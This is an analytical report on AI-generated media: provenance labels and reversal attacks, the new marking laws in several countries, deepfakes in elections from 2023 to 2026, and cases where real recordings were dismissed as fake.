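In *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study for Partnership on AI, Meta later acknowledged that it had been flagging content with minor AI edits. It changed the label to "AI info". Unlike a detector's false positive, this error may have started with accurate metadata, since an AI tool had touched some of the pictures. The original label turned a record of a small edit into a claim about the whole photograph. The new wording makes a weaker claim, but viewers still have to click on it to tell a retouched speck from an invented scene.

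Nobody seems to know how many real photographs got the AI label. The Post and Indicator uploaded synthetic items, so their figures don't include a false-positive rate. An auditor could estimate one by uploading a few hundred ordinary photographs, some untouched and others lightly edited in common programs, and counting how many get the label.

Someone could also cause this error deliberately. Young and colleagues call this a *reversal attack*, which makes real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In one example, the attacker uses an AI tool to erase or fill in an insignificant detail of a real photograph. The tool signs the result and truthfully records that AI modified it. A checker that reports only "AI-generated or modified" then gives the attacker an official-looking reason to dismiss the event. Young and colleagues propose showing a small copy of the original picture with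 the edited area marked, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

An attacker can discredit a real image by feeding it into a generator, asking for something very similar, and publishing a detector's verdict on the copy as if it applied to the original. Even a perfect detector would not prevent this, because its verdict on the copy would be correct. Reporters would have to find the original file and show that it differs from the copy.

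In the opposite attack, someone strips the marks from an AI image and re-signs it with a stolen camera certificate, adding a claim that a camera took it. The forgery succeeds until someone reports the theft and checking tools update their certificate lists. It relies on the same weakness that kept Horshack's pug image valid.

### Rules on marking and labelling

Until recently, nearly all of this was voluntary. Several governments now require general marking or labelling, apart from separate rules for campaign advertisements. The table lists five of these laws.

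| Rule | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Generator makers mark output so that software can detect it; professional users disclose deepfakes | Applies since 2 August 2026; makers of older systems had until 2 December to add marks |
| China's labelling measures | Generator makers add visible labels and metadata; platforms check uploads | In force since 1 September 2025 |
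| California AI Transparency Act | Generator makers with over a million monthly users add hidden marks and offer a public checker | In force since 2 August 2026; platforms follow in January 2027 and new cameras and phones in January 2028 |
| India's 2026 amendments to its IT rules | Generator makers label synthetic content; large platforms ask uploaders to declare it and check their answers | In force since 20 February 2026 |
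| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Providers of generative AI disclose that AI made the output | In force since January 2026 |

The European Commission describes two separate obligations, which are narrower than the EBU guide's claim that the EU requires labels on all AI-generated content. Makers of generators must mark the output in machine-readable form. People who use the generators must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic fakes of places and events as well as people, so the French coup video would qualify. But the disclosure duty covers only professional use, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). It is unclear whether a teenager who earned seven euros from the video counts as a professional user, and he lives outside the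 EU, in Burkina Faso. Content published before August needs no label.

A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 gives companies a recognised way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that only 82 signed the section for generator makers. Companies that don't sign must still comply and may have to explain their methods to national authorities. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

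California goes further on platforms, requiring large ones from January 2027 to detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it. This would outlaw much of what the Post found. The state attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce the law, according to Gonzalez in Compliance Week. Individuals cannot sue under it, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains, so a person harmed by an unmarked fake has to rely on a public official to act.

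Young and colleagues object that the Californian text demands marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, when no existing method comes close to that against a skilled attacker. They also object that the platform duty could cover ordinary camera metadata, which anyone can edit. If platforms display those data as provenance, someone could change the date on a real photograph of an old bombing, and the platform's notice would appear to confirm that it happened this week. That would make a cheapfake more convincing than it is now. Although Microsoft has a commercial interest in C2PA's signed records replacing older formats, the weakness is real.

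China's measures put more of the work on platforms. A platform must check each upload for the generator's metadata and add a visible label if it finds any. If the metadata are missing but the uploader has declared AI use, the label says that the item may be synthetic. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds signs of AI generation, it labels the item as suspected. The last category could catch fakes whose makers removed the marks, which the European and Californian marking rules mostly miss. But because it depends on detection, some real recordings will presumably get an official "suspected" label.

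India's 2025 draft rules would have required a visible label covering 10% of an image's area. The final rules dropped that figure and call for a prominent label instead. They rely heavily on what uploaders declare, and people who intend to deceive will lie, so the rules' effect depends largely on how well platforms check those declarations. South Korea's act places the duty to disclose on providers of generative AI. Young and colleagues report that it requires a clear notice when a synthetic voice, image or video is hard to tell from a real one, with certain exceptions.

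The best evidence on compliance comes from an audit that Indicator conducted with the human rights organisation WITNESS and published ten days after the European and Californian rules began to apply. The researchers looked for public checkers from 13 companies large enough to fall under the Californian law and found none for seven. Of the six that had one, only one company's checker recognised all the images from its own generator. These results were poor, but they came early, with the European deadline for existing systems still almost four months away, so a repeat this winter would be more informative. Compliance by companies in China, India and South Korea is harder to judge because Western audits have mostly covered Western apps.

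None of this work measures an effect on beliefs or harm. Young and colleagues come closest. They report an internal Microsoft analysis of how far marking methods might reduce 14 kinds of risk, including sexual deepfakes, phishing and the liar's dividend. They expected little benefit from any method for some of these risks. But they were predicting the effects of tools that few people use yet, and did not observe victims or voters.

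China offers the best chance of a direct test because its measures have applied for more than a year and bind both generators and platforms. Researchers could compare how many synthetic clips on Chinese apps had labels before and after September 2025, and whether reports of fraud using fake faces and voices fell. The study would need a comparison country, because other things also changed over that period, including the quality of the generators. They could also ask whether Chinese viewers now doubt unlabelled real video more or less than before the rules.

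## What was observed in elections from 2023 to 2026

Countries with about half of the world's population held national elections in 2024, and many people expected synthetic media to disrupt them. That January, the World Economic Forum's yearly survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years, partly because of AI. Researchers then counted the fakes that surfaced and found far fewer than the forecasts implied. Most false election content was still made with older methods.

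### The counts from 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, using a database compiled by Wired magazine. They judged that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters so that the government could not punish the people behind the reports. For the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. This is good evidence against the claim that AI made election lies possible. It is weaker evidence against worries about volume, because an impressionist charges for every recording, while additional recordings from a voice generator cost almost nothing.

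The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral items during the British general election and 11 across the French and European Parliament elections. It found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election, but said it lacked the data to rule this out.

Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation on elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checking partners rated around the year's major votes. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, catalogued about 1,000 false claims about the presidential race and found AI in about 6% of them.

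Fact-checkers choose which posts to check, and one fake can draw more views than fifty others combined, so none of these percentages is a share of what voters saw. The counts also omit fakes that nobody recognised, which are the most likely to have deceived people.

Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of Democrats received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. The call was the best-known covert fake of the American campaign. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes. Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of voter suppression. The call was always likely to be discovered because it reached thousands of people, whereas a fake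 sent to a few private chat groups would be much harder to find.

### Slovakia in 2023

People who think a deepfake has already decided an election usually point to Slovakia's vote on 30 September 2023. Two days before it, a recording began to spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both called it a fake, and fact-checkers at AFP found signs of AI manipulation. The recording was hard to rebut because Slovakia bans campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, and Meta's rules on manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with 22.9% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%, and Fico became prime minister.

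The recording was released at a nearly ideal time for a forger, but the margin was large. For it to have decided first place, about one in eight of Progressive Slovakia's supporters would have had to switch to Smer, or more than one in five would have had to stay at home. The five-point gap is also ten times the loss in the earlier rough calculation for a fake released the night before a vote. Even after Smer came first, Fico needed two other parties to form a government.

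The argument that the recording decided the election relies mostly on polls, which are weak evidence for it. Some late polls had Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, but so did exit polls, which question people who have already voted. If the recording had changed those people's votes, their answers would have reflected it. The exit polls must have been wrong for some other reason, and the late polls may have been wrong for the same one. Smer had also led most polls earlier in the year.

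In a 2024 article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik put more weight on why the recording found an audience. Many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions, and politicians had been spreading false claims for years. The recording could still have lowered Progressive Slovakia's vote share by half a percentage point without anyone being able to tell.

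### Canada and Ireland in 2025

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* used a detector to look for synthetic images in 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, rather than listing notable cases. The detector flagged 5.86% of the election-related images as synthetic. Most of the flagged images were harmless, and the harmful ones drew only 0.12% of all views on X. This method can catch fakes that no journalist noticed, but the detector's errors affect its results. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of real images, about a sixth of its flags would be mistakes, and at 5% most of them would be. False flags would mean the true share of fakes was smaller, so they don't threaten the conclusion that harmful fakes got little attention, though missed fakes might.

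Three days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a Facebook account posted a video made to look like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. It showed a synthetic Catherine Connolly, the left-wing independent who was leading the polls, announcing her withdrawal, and an imitation newsreader telling viewers that the vote would not go ahead. Connolly denounced the video, Meta removed it within hours, and she won with 63% of first-preference votes.

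A fake withdrawal is in some ways a cleverer tactic than a fake scandal, because the candidate's supporters only have to stay at home, without thinking any worse of her. But it is also very easy to check, because every news outlet will contradict it and the candidate can appear in public. Connolly's share of the vote was more than twice that of her main rival, so the video could have cost her thousands of votes without anyone noticing. The same video would have been much more serious in a race as close as some American ones.

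### The American midterms

American campaigns were cautious about AI in 2024 because they feared how the press and the public would react, according to a study cited in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). Some of the AI content they did show voters was openly AI, such as the chatbot versions of three presidential candidates that the Social Science Research Council describes. OpenAI suspended two of them.

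Two years later, at least one side had mostly abandoned its caution. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of AI ads in May and updated it through the campaign. The table also includes the total that Deck (2026) reported after the vote in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

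| Count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads from the Republican side | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| Early September | at least 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | under 30% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given |

The group had detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). But AI ads were still a small share of total ad spending. Even $187 million is under 3% of the total, which had passed $7 billion by 29 October, according to *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026).

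These counts include every ad that visibly used AI, and many of those ads are not deepfakes. Rogelberg notes that the AI might only replace stock footage of a handshake. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* describes a Democratic candidate's ad in Maryland that briefly showed synthetic men in suits tossing golden basketballs. The researchers consider every total an undercount, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and subtle uses of AI are hard to see.

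The share of ads with a disclaimer seems to have fallen over the summer, but the change in method probably explains part of that. In May, the researchers found ads mainly through news reports and by searching for disclaimers, which only turns up ads that have one. By September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, its own coders were also flagging ads that looked synthetic. Ads with a disclaimer rose from 16 to about 51, while those without rose from 17 to about 113, more than twice as many.

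Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, attributes the imbalance between the parties to Republicans' friendlier view of AI. But the gap among voters seems too small to produce a ratio of nine ads to one. In a May poll quoted in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 22% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats called AI "mostly good". President Trump's own use of AI imagery probably mattered more, since it showed Republican candidates that nobody in the party would punish them for using it. Democrats also saw an advantage in avoiding AI. An ad for James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, carried the line "Made by humans, not AI", according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*.

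### Open attacks and covert fakes

Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and the ads against him falsified different things. In March the Republican Party's Senate committee released a video of a synthetic Talarico reading posts he had written years before. The video was labeled "AI-generated" in a corner, in type that The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* calls easy to miss.

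In June the conservative group Citizens for Sanity ran an AI ad that showed him in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring". Probably no viewer thought he had really performed the song, but some may well have concluded that he supports sex-change surgery for children, which Tuquero reports he opposes. Another ad showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border, a reference to a real remark in which he had also asked for "a lock on the door". The group's six AI ads gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook.

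An ad from Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, is harder to classify. According to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), the ad was realistic and its synthetic Talarico delivered statements based on real ones, but it combined them, dropped some of the context and changed some of the wording. A viewer could recognise the video as AI and still not know which words were Talarico's.

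All of these ads had a known sponsor who wanted credit for the attack or at least did not hide. The makers of the Slovak recording and the Irish bulletin, by contrast, needed people to believe that the scene had happened and that nobody with an interest in the result had made it. An open attack can still mislead, much as a selective quotation does in an ordinary attack ad. An "AI-generated" label helps little here because viewers already knew that Talarico never wore the dress, and the label does not address the claim about surgery.

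Open attacks may also work on people who are not fooled. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that negative feelings about a public figure can persist even when viewers know a scene is synthetic. This is consistent with the experiment in which a fake speech lowered opinions of Nancy Pelosi among people who found it hard to believe.

The Wesleyan figures cover only paid ads, so they would not include a convincing fake that an anonymous account posted in the last week of the midterms.

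### Whether the ads worked

Talarico won. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, an NPR report published after Republican losses up and down the ballot, Javaid (2026) quoted Republican strategists who think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. The headline may be right, but an election result like this is weak evidence for it.

The best-known ad test of the campaign came from the AAPC Foundation, a non-profit linked to the trade body for American political consultants. Its researchers put AI disclaimers on real and fake videos. According to FiftyPlusOne, viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but trusted them less and were less receptive to the message. FiftyPlusOne concludes that AI ads might backfire, but the experiment compared videos with and without a disclaimer, so it shows that labels weaken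 ads, not that synthetic video does. Most of the AI ads in the midterms had no label.

The foundation also polled 1,568 likely voters. According to Shuham, about nine in ten said that using AI to show an opponent saying something they never said was "completely unacceptable", whether or not the video disclosed the use of AI. But voters also tell pollsters that they dislike negative advertising, and campaigns keep buying it. A Republican who disapproves of the Paxton ad may still vote for Paxton, or may like Talarico less after seeing it.

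The election results are mixed, and a selection of them could support almost any conclusion. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky lost his Republican primary after an ad showed a deepfake of him holding hands with two left-wing congresswomen. But his opponent had Trump's endorsement, the race drew $33 million in ad spending, and Massie's side ran AI ads too. In Texas, Paxton and Senator John Cornyn both used AI in their primary, so the race was bound to produce both a winner and a loser who had used it. Andrew Cuomo made AI ads in the 2025 race for mayor of New York and lost.

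Much else was happening in the Texas Senate race. Over $112 million was spent on ads there in less than three weeks of September, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Outside groups accounted for 82.5% of it, and Paxton himself spent almost nothing. Nationally, voters turned against the party that had bought about nine-tenths of the AI ads. That swing would make the ads look ineffective even if they had gained their sponsors a percentage point everywhere. It would also hide any backlash, since nobody could tell how many of the lost votes were due to the ads.

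Even a comparison of many races could miss a small effect from AI ads. Suppose the ads gain half a point for the side that runs them, and results typically miss their forecasts by about five points for other reasons (both numbers are invented). A researcher would need about 1,570 races with AI ads and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and a midterm has only about 500 races for Congress and governor. If the ads gained two points, about 100 races of each kind would be enough, but campaigns don't choose at random where to run them. They spend most where the race is close or where they are in trouble, and both would distort the comparison. The midterms are therefore decent evidence against an effect of five or ten points, but they can't distinguish an effect of half a point from none, and half a point decides a few races every cycle.

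A campaign could compare the effects of synthetic and ordinary attack ads by running a synthetic version in some randomly chosen media markets and an ordinary version, with the same quotations, in others. Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas used a similar method when it let political scientists randomise the timing and volume of about $2 million of television ads across the state's markets. The ads raised his support, but most of the effect was gone within about a week.

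### State disclosure laws

No federal law covers deepfakes in political ads. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws that did, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most require a visible or audible notice that the content is AI-generated. A few, such as Maryland and Texas, ban realistic impersonations intended to deceive voters. Others, such as Montana and Virginia, give people a right over their own likeness, so a candidate can sue much as a trademark owner would.

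These laws leave large gaps. Many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before a vote. The Texas ban covers 30 days, so it did not apply to the Talarico videos of March and June or the Paxton ad circulating in early September. A bill to require disclosure in Texas political ads passed the state House last year but stalled in the Senate (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Courts have struck down laws in California and Hawaii for failing to exempt satire, which the First Amendment protects.

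Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that much of the damage will be done before Texas's 30-day window opens. That is plausible for an ad that introduces an unknown candidate to voters. For a single fake about a well-known candidate, the window probably covers the right period, because the damage in the Pelosi experiment had mostly faded within five days.

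Disclosure laws can be slow to enforce. Oregon's 2024 law was not tested until 2026, according to *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026). Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress, posted unlabelled AI videos of his Democratic rivals, including one in which the governor and a congresswoman menace children in a Satanic ritual. That video had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by July. A Democratic candidate in another district complained on 15 May, days before the primary, which Lockwood lost. The state was still investigating in July.

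Lockwood's best defence is that the law covers only depictions that "a reasonable person would believe" show real conduct, and the governor's eyes in the video glow red. Republicans made a similar argument in New York, where Democrats asked election officials to investigate an unlabelled ad that the campaign behind it called satire. Exempting absurd depictions makes sense if the aim is to prevent people from being fooled about events, but then the laws miss attacks like the depiction of Talarico singing.

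The penalties are also small next to campaign budgets. Lockwood could face a fine of up to $10,000, about 2% of the average cost of an AI ad in September, which was nearly $500,000 based on the Wesleyan figures. If disclaimers make viewers less receptive, as the AAPC Foundation's test suggests, some campaigns will find it cheaper to risk the fine. Orders to take an ad down probably deter more. In most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue for such an order, but even a quick court may be too slow in a campaign's last days.

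No published study seems to have tested whether these laws changed what campaigns did. The share of ads with a disclosure fell, but the Wesleyan totals mix states that require a disclaimer with states that don't, and include AI uses that no law covers, so the fall is not evidence that the laws failed. Researchers may already have the data for a better test, which would compare disclaimer rates for deepfakes of opponents in ads that aired in states with and without a disclosure law. They could also test the Texas ban. If it has any effect, realistic deepfakes of candidates should have become rarer there after 4 October, when the 30-day window opened, than in states with no such deadline.

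## Cases in which real footage was called fake

Researchers kept lists of the fakes that surfaced in recent elections, but nobody seems to have kept a similar list of genuine recordings dismissed as fake. The evidence on such denials outside surveys therefore consists of individual cases that journalists followed up. In several of these cases, people ran detectors on the disputed recording. The survey experiments on denial did not test the use of detectors.

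| Recording | Who called it fake | What detection tools found | Was it real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabonese president's New Year address, 2018 | A political rival and many viewers | No alteration | Almost certainly |
| Tamil Nadu minister's first audio clip, 2023 | The minister | Three teams disagreed | Unknown |
| Tamil Nadu minister's second audio clip, 2023 | The minister | Three teams judged it authentic | Very probably |
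| Leaked conversation between Sudanese politicians, 2023 | One of the speakers | None reported | Yes |
| Crowd at a Kamala Harris rally, 2024 | Donald Trump | No sign of AI | Yes |
| Objects thrown from a White House window, 2025 | Donald Trump | Not needed | Yes |
| Benjamin Netanyahu in a café, 2026 | X users and the chatbot Grok | Conflicting results | Yes |
| Images of French riots, 2026 | Emmanuel Macron | Nothing to test, since he named no image | Some real, some fake |

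### Denials that witnesses could answer

Kamala Harris landed at Detroit's airport for a rally on 7 August 2024, and a member of her campaign staff photographed the crowd in front of her plane. Donald Trump's supporters called the picture AI-generated for days before Trump made the same claim and said that nobody had been waiting there. Reporters and photographers from the Associated Press and other organisations had documented the crowd from the tarmac, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump, railing about crowd sizes, falsely claims a photo from a Harris* (2024). NPR (2024) reported that the lighting looked a little unusual but that the crowd matched video, other photographs and the account of its own correspondent.

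Hany Farid told the news agency AFP that two detection models had found no trace of AI in the photograph of Harris's crowd. According to The Journal, he suspected that somebody had only adjusted its brightness and contrast and perhaps sharpened it. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University also found no evidence of AI. The BBC's *Trump falsely claims Harris crowd was faked* addressed the doubters' objections, such as the missing number on the plane's tail, which is also missing in other pictures of the plane.

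These tests were correct but made little difference, because thousands of people had stood on the tarmac and could have confirmed the crowd was real even if every detector had flagged the photograph. Goldstein and Lohn reasoned that a false denial is riskier when many people saw the event. Trump made his despite that risk, so he may have believed what his supporters were posting or been speaking to people who needed no persuading.

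In September 2025 an Instagram account posted a video of somebody dropping a black bag from a second-floor window of the White House. An official told Time that it showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance". Hours later Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated, saying that the windows don't open (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Although nobody had accused him of anything, he then added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI", Newsday reported. He may have been joking, but the remark clearly describes the liar's dividend.

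### Two audio clips from Tamil Nadu

Detection was more useful in a case where only the speakers knew whether the recording was real. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led the Bharatiya Janata Party in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second recording in which the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. According to The Hindu, Thiagarajan called the clip fabricated and said that a technical analysis "clearly shows it is not authentic".

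Three days later Annamalai released a second clip, 56 seconds long and much clearer, in which Thiagarajan seemed to criticise his own party and praise its rival. He denied that one too. He shared deepfakes of Barack Obama, Trump and an Indian politician to show how easily someone could fake a recording, according to Scroll.in's *Tamil Nadu minister says audio clips of him criticising DMK are fake* (2023).

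For *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), the news site Rest of World had three teams test both clips. Researchers at the University of Naples collected 50 minutes of clean speech from three of the minister's public talks and measured how far the voice in each clip departed from it. The voice in the first clip matched at the start and then drifted away, which they said might be due to noise. The second stayed within their threshold throughout. The company DeepMedia could not reach a conclusion about the first clip and found the second authentic. Reality Defender, another company, called the second clip likely authentic and the first "very likely fake" because several words were missing or garbled.

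So the tests contradicted one denial and left the other open. An ally of the minister could truthfully quote Reality Defender on the first clip and leave out the other two teams' results. Noise also helped the minister, because a forger might add it to hide flaws, but a secret recording of a real conversation may be noisy too. An accuser with a genuine recording therefore has good reason to release the cleanest copy.

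DeepMedia supported its verdict partly by arguing that no speech generator could produce that southern Indian accent so faithfully, an argument that was fair in 2023 but would be weak now.

Rest of World published the tests in July, more than two months after the first denial. By then Thiagarajan had lost the finance ministry in a reshuffle, though he kept a seat in the cabinet. The outcome doesn't show whether his denials helped him, because his party may have believed the clips or just wanted the row to end.

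### When a detector sided with the doubters

In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli government published a photograph of a child's burned body. Somebody ran it through a free public detector, which marked it as AI-generated, and a screenshot of the result spread on X as proof that Israel had invented the death. Farid examined the photograph and found no sign that AI had made it, but people who already doubted the killing could cite the detector's result as evidence.

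A longer episode began on 12 March 2026, when the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spoke on video about the war with Iran. In one blurry frame he seemed to have six fingers, and some users concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. Fact-checkers showed that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the finger was evidence of AI.

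Three days later Netanyahu posted a video of himself ordering coffee and holding up both hands. Grok responded that it was "100% sure" the video was a deepfake, according to NDTV (2026). It based this partly on the lack of reports of such an event, which is a poor test for an event that has just happened. IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* (2026) reported that one X user called the video "78.9% likely" to be AI-generated. *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026) reported that another tool scored it at 96.9%.

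Specialists did better, though their results varied. Three expert teams examined the café video for Chowdhury, using lip-sync, face-swap, sound and motion analysis, and judged it very likely authentic. Some of their tools flagged odd pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. Farid's company, GetReal Security, found no sign of AI. Tuquero (2026) reports in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* that two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results.

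The most convincing evidence came from the café, which posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero also matched the beams and shelves in the video to those in footage that a design studio had posted the previous September. The Northwestern researchers read the date on the shop's terminal as 2026, not 2024 as doubters had claimed. A forger could now copy a known interior, but the café would also have had to lie about the visit.

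Netanyahu posted another video the next day, and users noticed that his ring seemed to vanish in some frames. More footage gives doubters more chances to find something suspicious. If one frame in a thousand contained a suspicious-looking glitch, and these glitches occurred independently, a minute of genuine video (about 1,500 frames) would have a 78% chance of containing at least one. Tal Hagin, an analyst whom Chowdhury interviewed, noticed that when someone refuted one piece of supposed evidence, people moved on to the next without reconsidering.

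Chowdhury concludes that the experts' verdict did not matter because the internet had already decided. That judgement is based on what people posted, and anyone whom the café video reassured had little reason to post about it. Tuquero cites a count of 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" in nine days, but this presumably includes people quoting the rumour to refute it. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many people believed it. Netanyahu was commenting on riots in France seven months later, which showed that he was alive. Someone trying to prove that a bombing happened can't rely on later public appearances.

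Requiring two detectors to agree would often prevent such errors. When Ali ran five tools on 400 images, the rule cut false alarms from 28% of the real photographs to 2%, while the share of AI images caught fell only from 98% to 91.5%. But the café video got high scores twice, and if those scores came from different tools, the rule would still have flagged it.

### When detection had little to decide

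Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from public view. On 31 December the government released a video of his New Year address, in which he moved stiffly. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against him twice, argued that it was a deepfake, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019). A week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing the strange video as proof that something was wrong with the president. Forensic analysis later found no alteration, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves*. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes his appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

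There is little evidence that fear of deepfakes nearly toppled Bongo's government, though people often cite the case as an example of that. Something was wrong with Bongo, and a soldier who took the video to be entirely real could also have concluded this. The forensic analysis came after the coup attempt, and it could only have shown that the man on screen was Bongo, not that he was fit to govern. He stayed in office until another coup in 2023.

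Macron's case is different because he did not dispute a particular recording. Riots followed demonstrations across France on 17 October 2026, and four days later he complained that AI-generated images of events that had never happened in France were circulating. He did not identify the images or say how anyone had established that they were fake, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), which relays AFP and Associated Press reports. Reuters had documented real clashes and fires. Le Monde had also described allegedly AI-generated pictures, including one of a demonstrator dressed as the Pink Panther.

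Fact-checkers found synthetic pictures of French protests that same week, so Macron was probably right that some images were fake, and his remark is not a documented false denial. But no detector can test a remark that names no image, and even a true one may lower belief in real clips as well as fake ones, as the general warnings did in the experiments. Popular AI argues that officials should name the clip, give a repeatable method, and issue a correction if they are wrong. That seems fair, and it would take an honest official very little effort.

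### Why people in Sudan believed or doubted

The best evidence on how ordinary viewers respond to such disputes comes from Sudan, where the army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, read the most-liked replies to two posts on X. One, from March 2024, shared a fake recording in which the army's leader, General Burhan, seemed to plan an attack on civilians. In the other, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked conversation was AI-generated, but later investigation showed that it was real.

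Of the 106 replies to the fake recording, 82% expressed distrust. Mohamed sorted the reasons that these people gave.

| Reason for distrusting the post | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Distrust of the person who posted it | 37% |
| Claims that did not fit the facts | 19.2% |
| Accepting the recording but rejecting the caption | 16.4% |
| Support for the army leader | 15.1% |
| Use of AI | 10.3% |
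| Other | 2.1% |

The paper states that AI came up in 10.3% of comments, but this must be a share of the reasons given, because a comment could give up to three reasons and the shares add up to 100%. The figures fit a total of 146 reasons from 87 distrustful comments. AI would then account for 15 reasons, so about one in six distrustful comments mentioned it, which is still very few given that the recording was synthetic.

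The fake also deceived more people than the overall figure of 82% suggests. Ten commenters trusted the post. By the same reconstruction, another 24 believed the recording was genuine but defended what Burhan seemed to say in it, for instance by arguing that the army was right to use the buildings. Together, the two groups were about a third of the commenters. The 24 rejected the post because they supported the army, not because they had spotted a fake, so a better detector would have changed little about their reasons.

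Of 105 replies to Ardol's denial, 91% expressed distrust and two expressed belief. The most common reason given for distrust, at 35%, was that AI could not have made the recording. One commenter pointed to a satellite navigation device in the background and to voices talking over each other. Others called on Ardol to stand by his words, or mocked the idea that anyone would bother to fake him.

Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that the paramilitary leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead and that every sign of life was AI-generated. In May 2023 a forensic check found that an audio message from Hemedti was very likely authentic, according to Rest of World. Mohamed cites a later survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, of 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing the rumour. Only 52.6% believed that the video was real.

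Mohamed attributes both results to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by what they want to be true. Many Sudanese disliked Ardol, and many wanted Hemedti dead. The results fit this explanation, but people also had other reasons for doubt. Ardol had an obvious reason to lie, and a warlord who stays out of sight in wartime may really be dead. Popular replies on X are also a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, and Mohamed left out profane ones, which may have been the angriest.

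### Rapid help from forensic experts

The human rights organisation WITNESS, which took part in the audit of AI companies' checking tools, arranged the tests of the two Tamil Nadu clips, the Hemedti message and the café video. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force takes suspicious clips from journalists and fact-checkers and passes them to academic and commercial specialists. Several teams usually examine a clip separately, using both software and their own inspection, and report in graded terms such as "very likely authentic". According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), about 40 experts analysed dozens of clips in a pilot project and investigated six cases in depth, four of them audio.

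The group also helped fact-checkers establish that a 25-minute speech attributed to Burkina Faso's military ruler was almost certainly AI-made, according to Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake*. One copy of the speech had 626,000 likes on Facebook.

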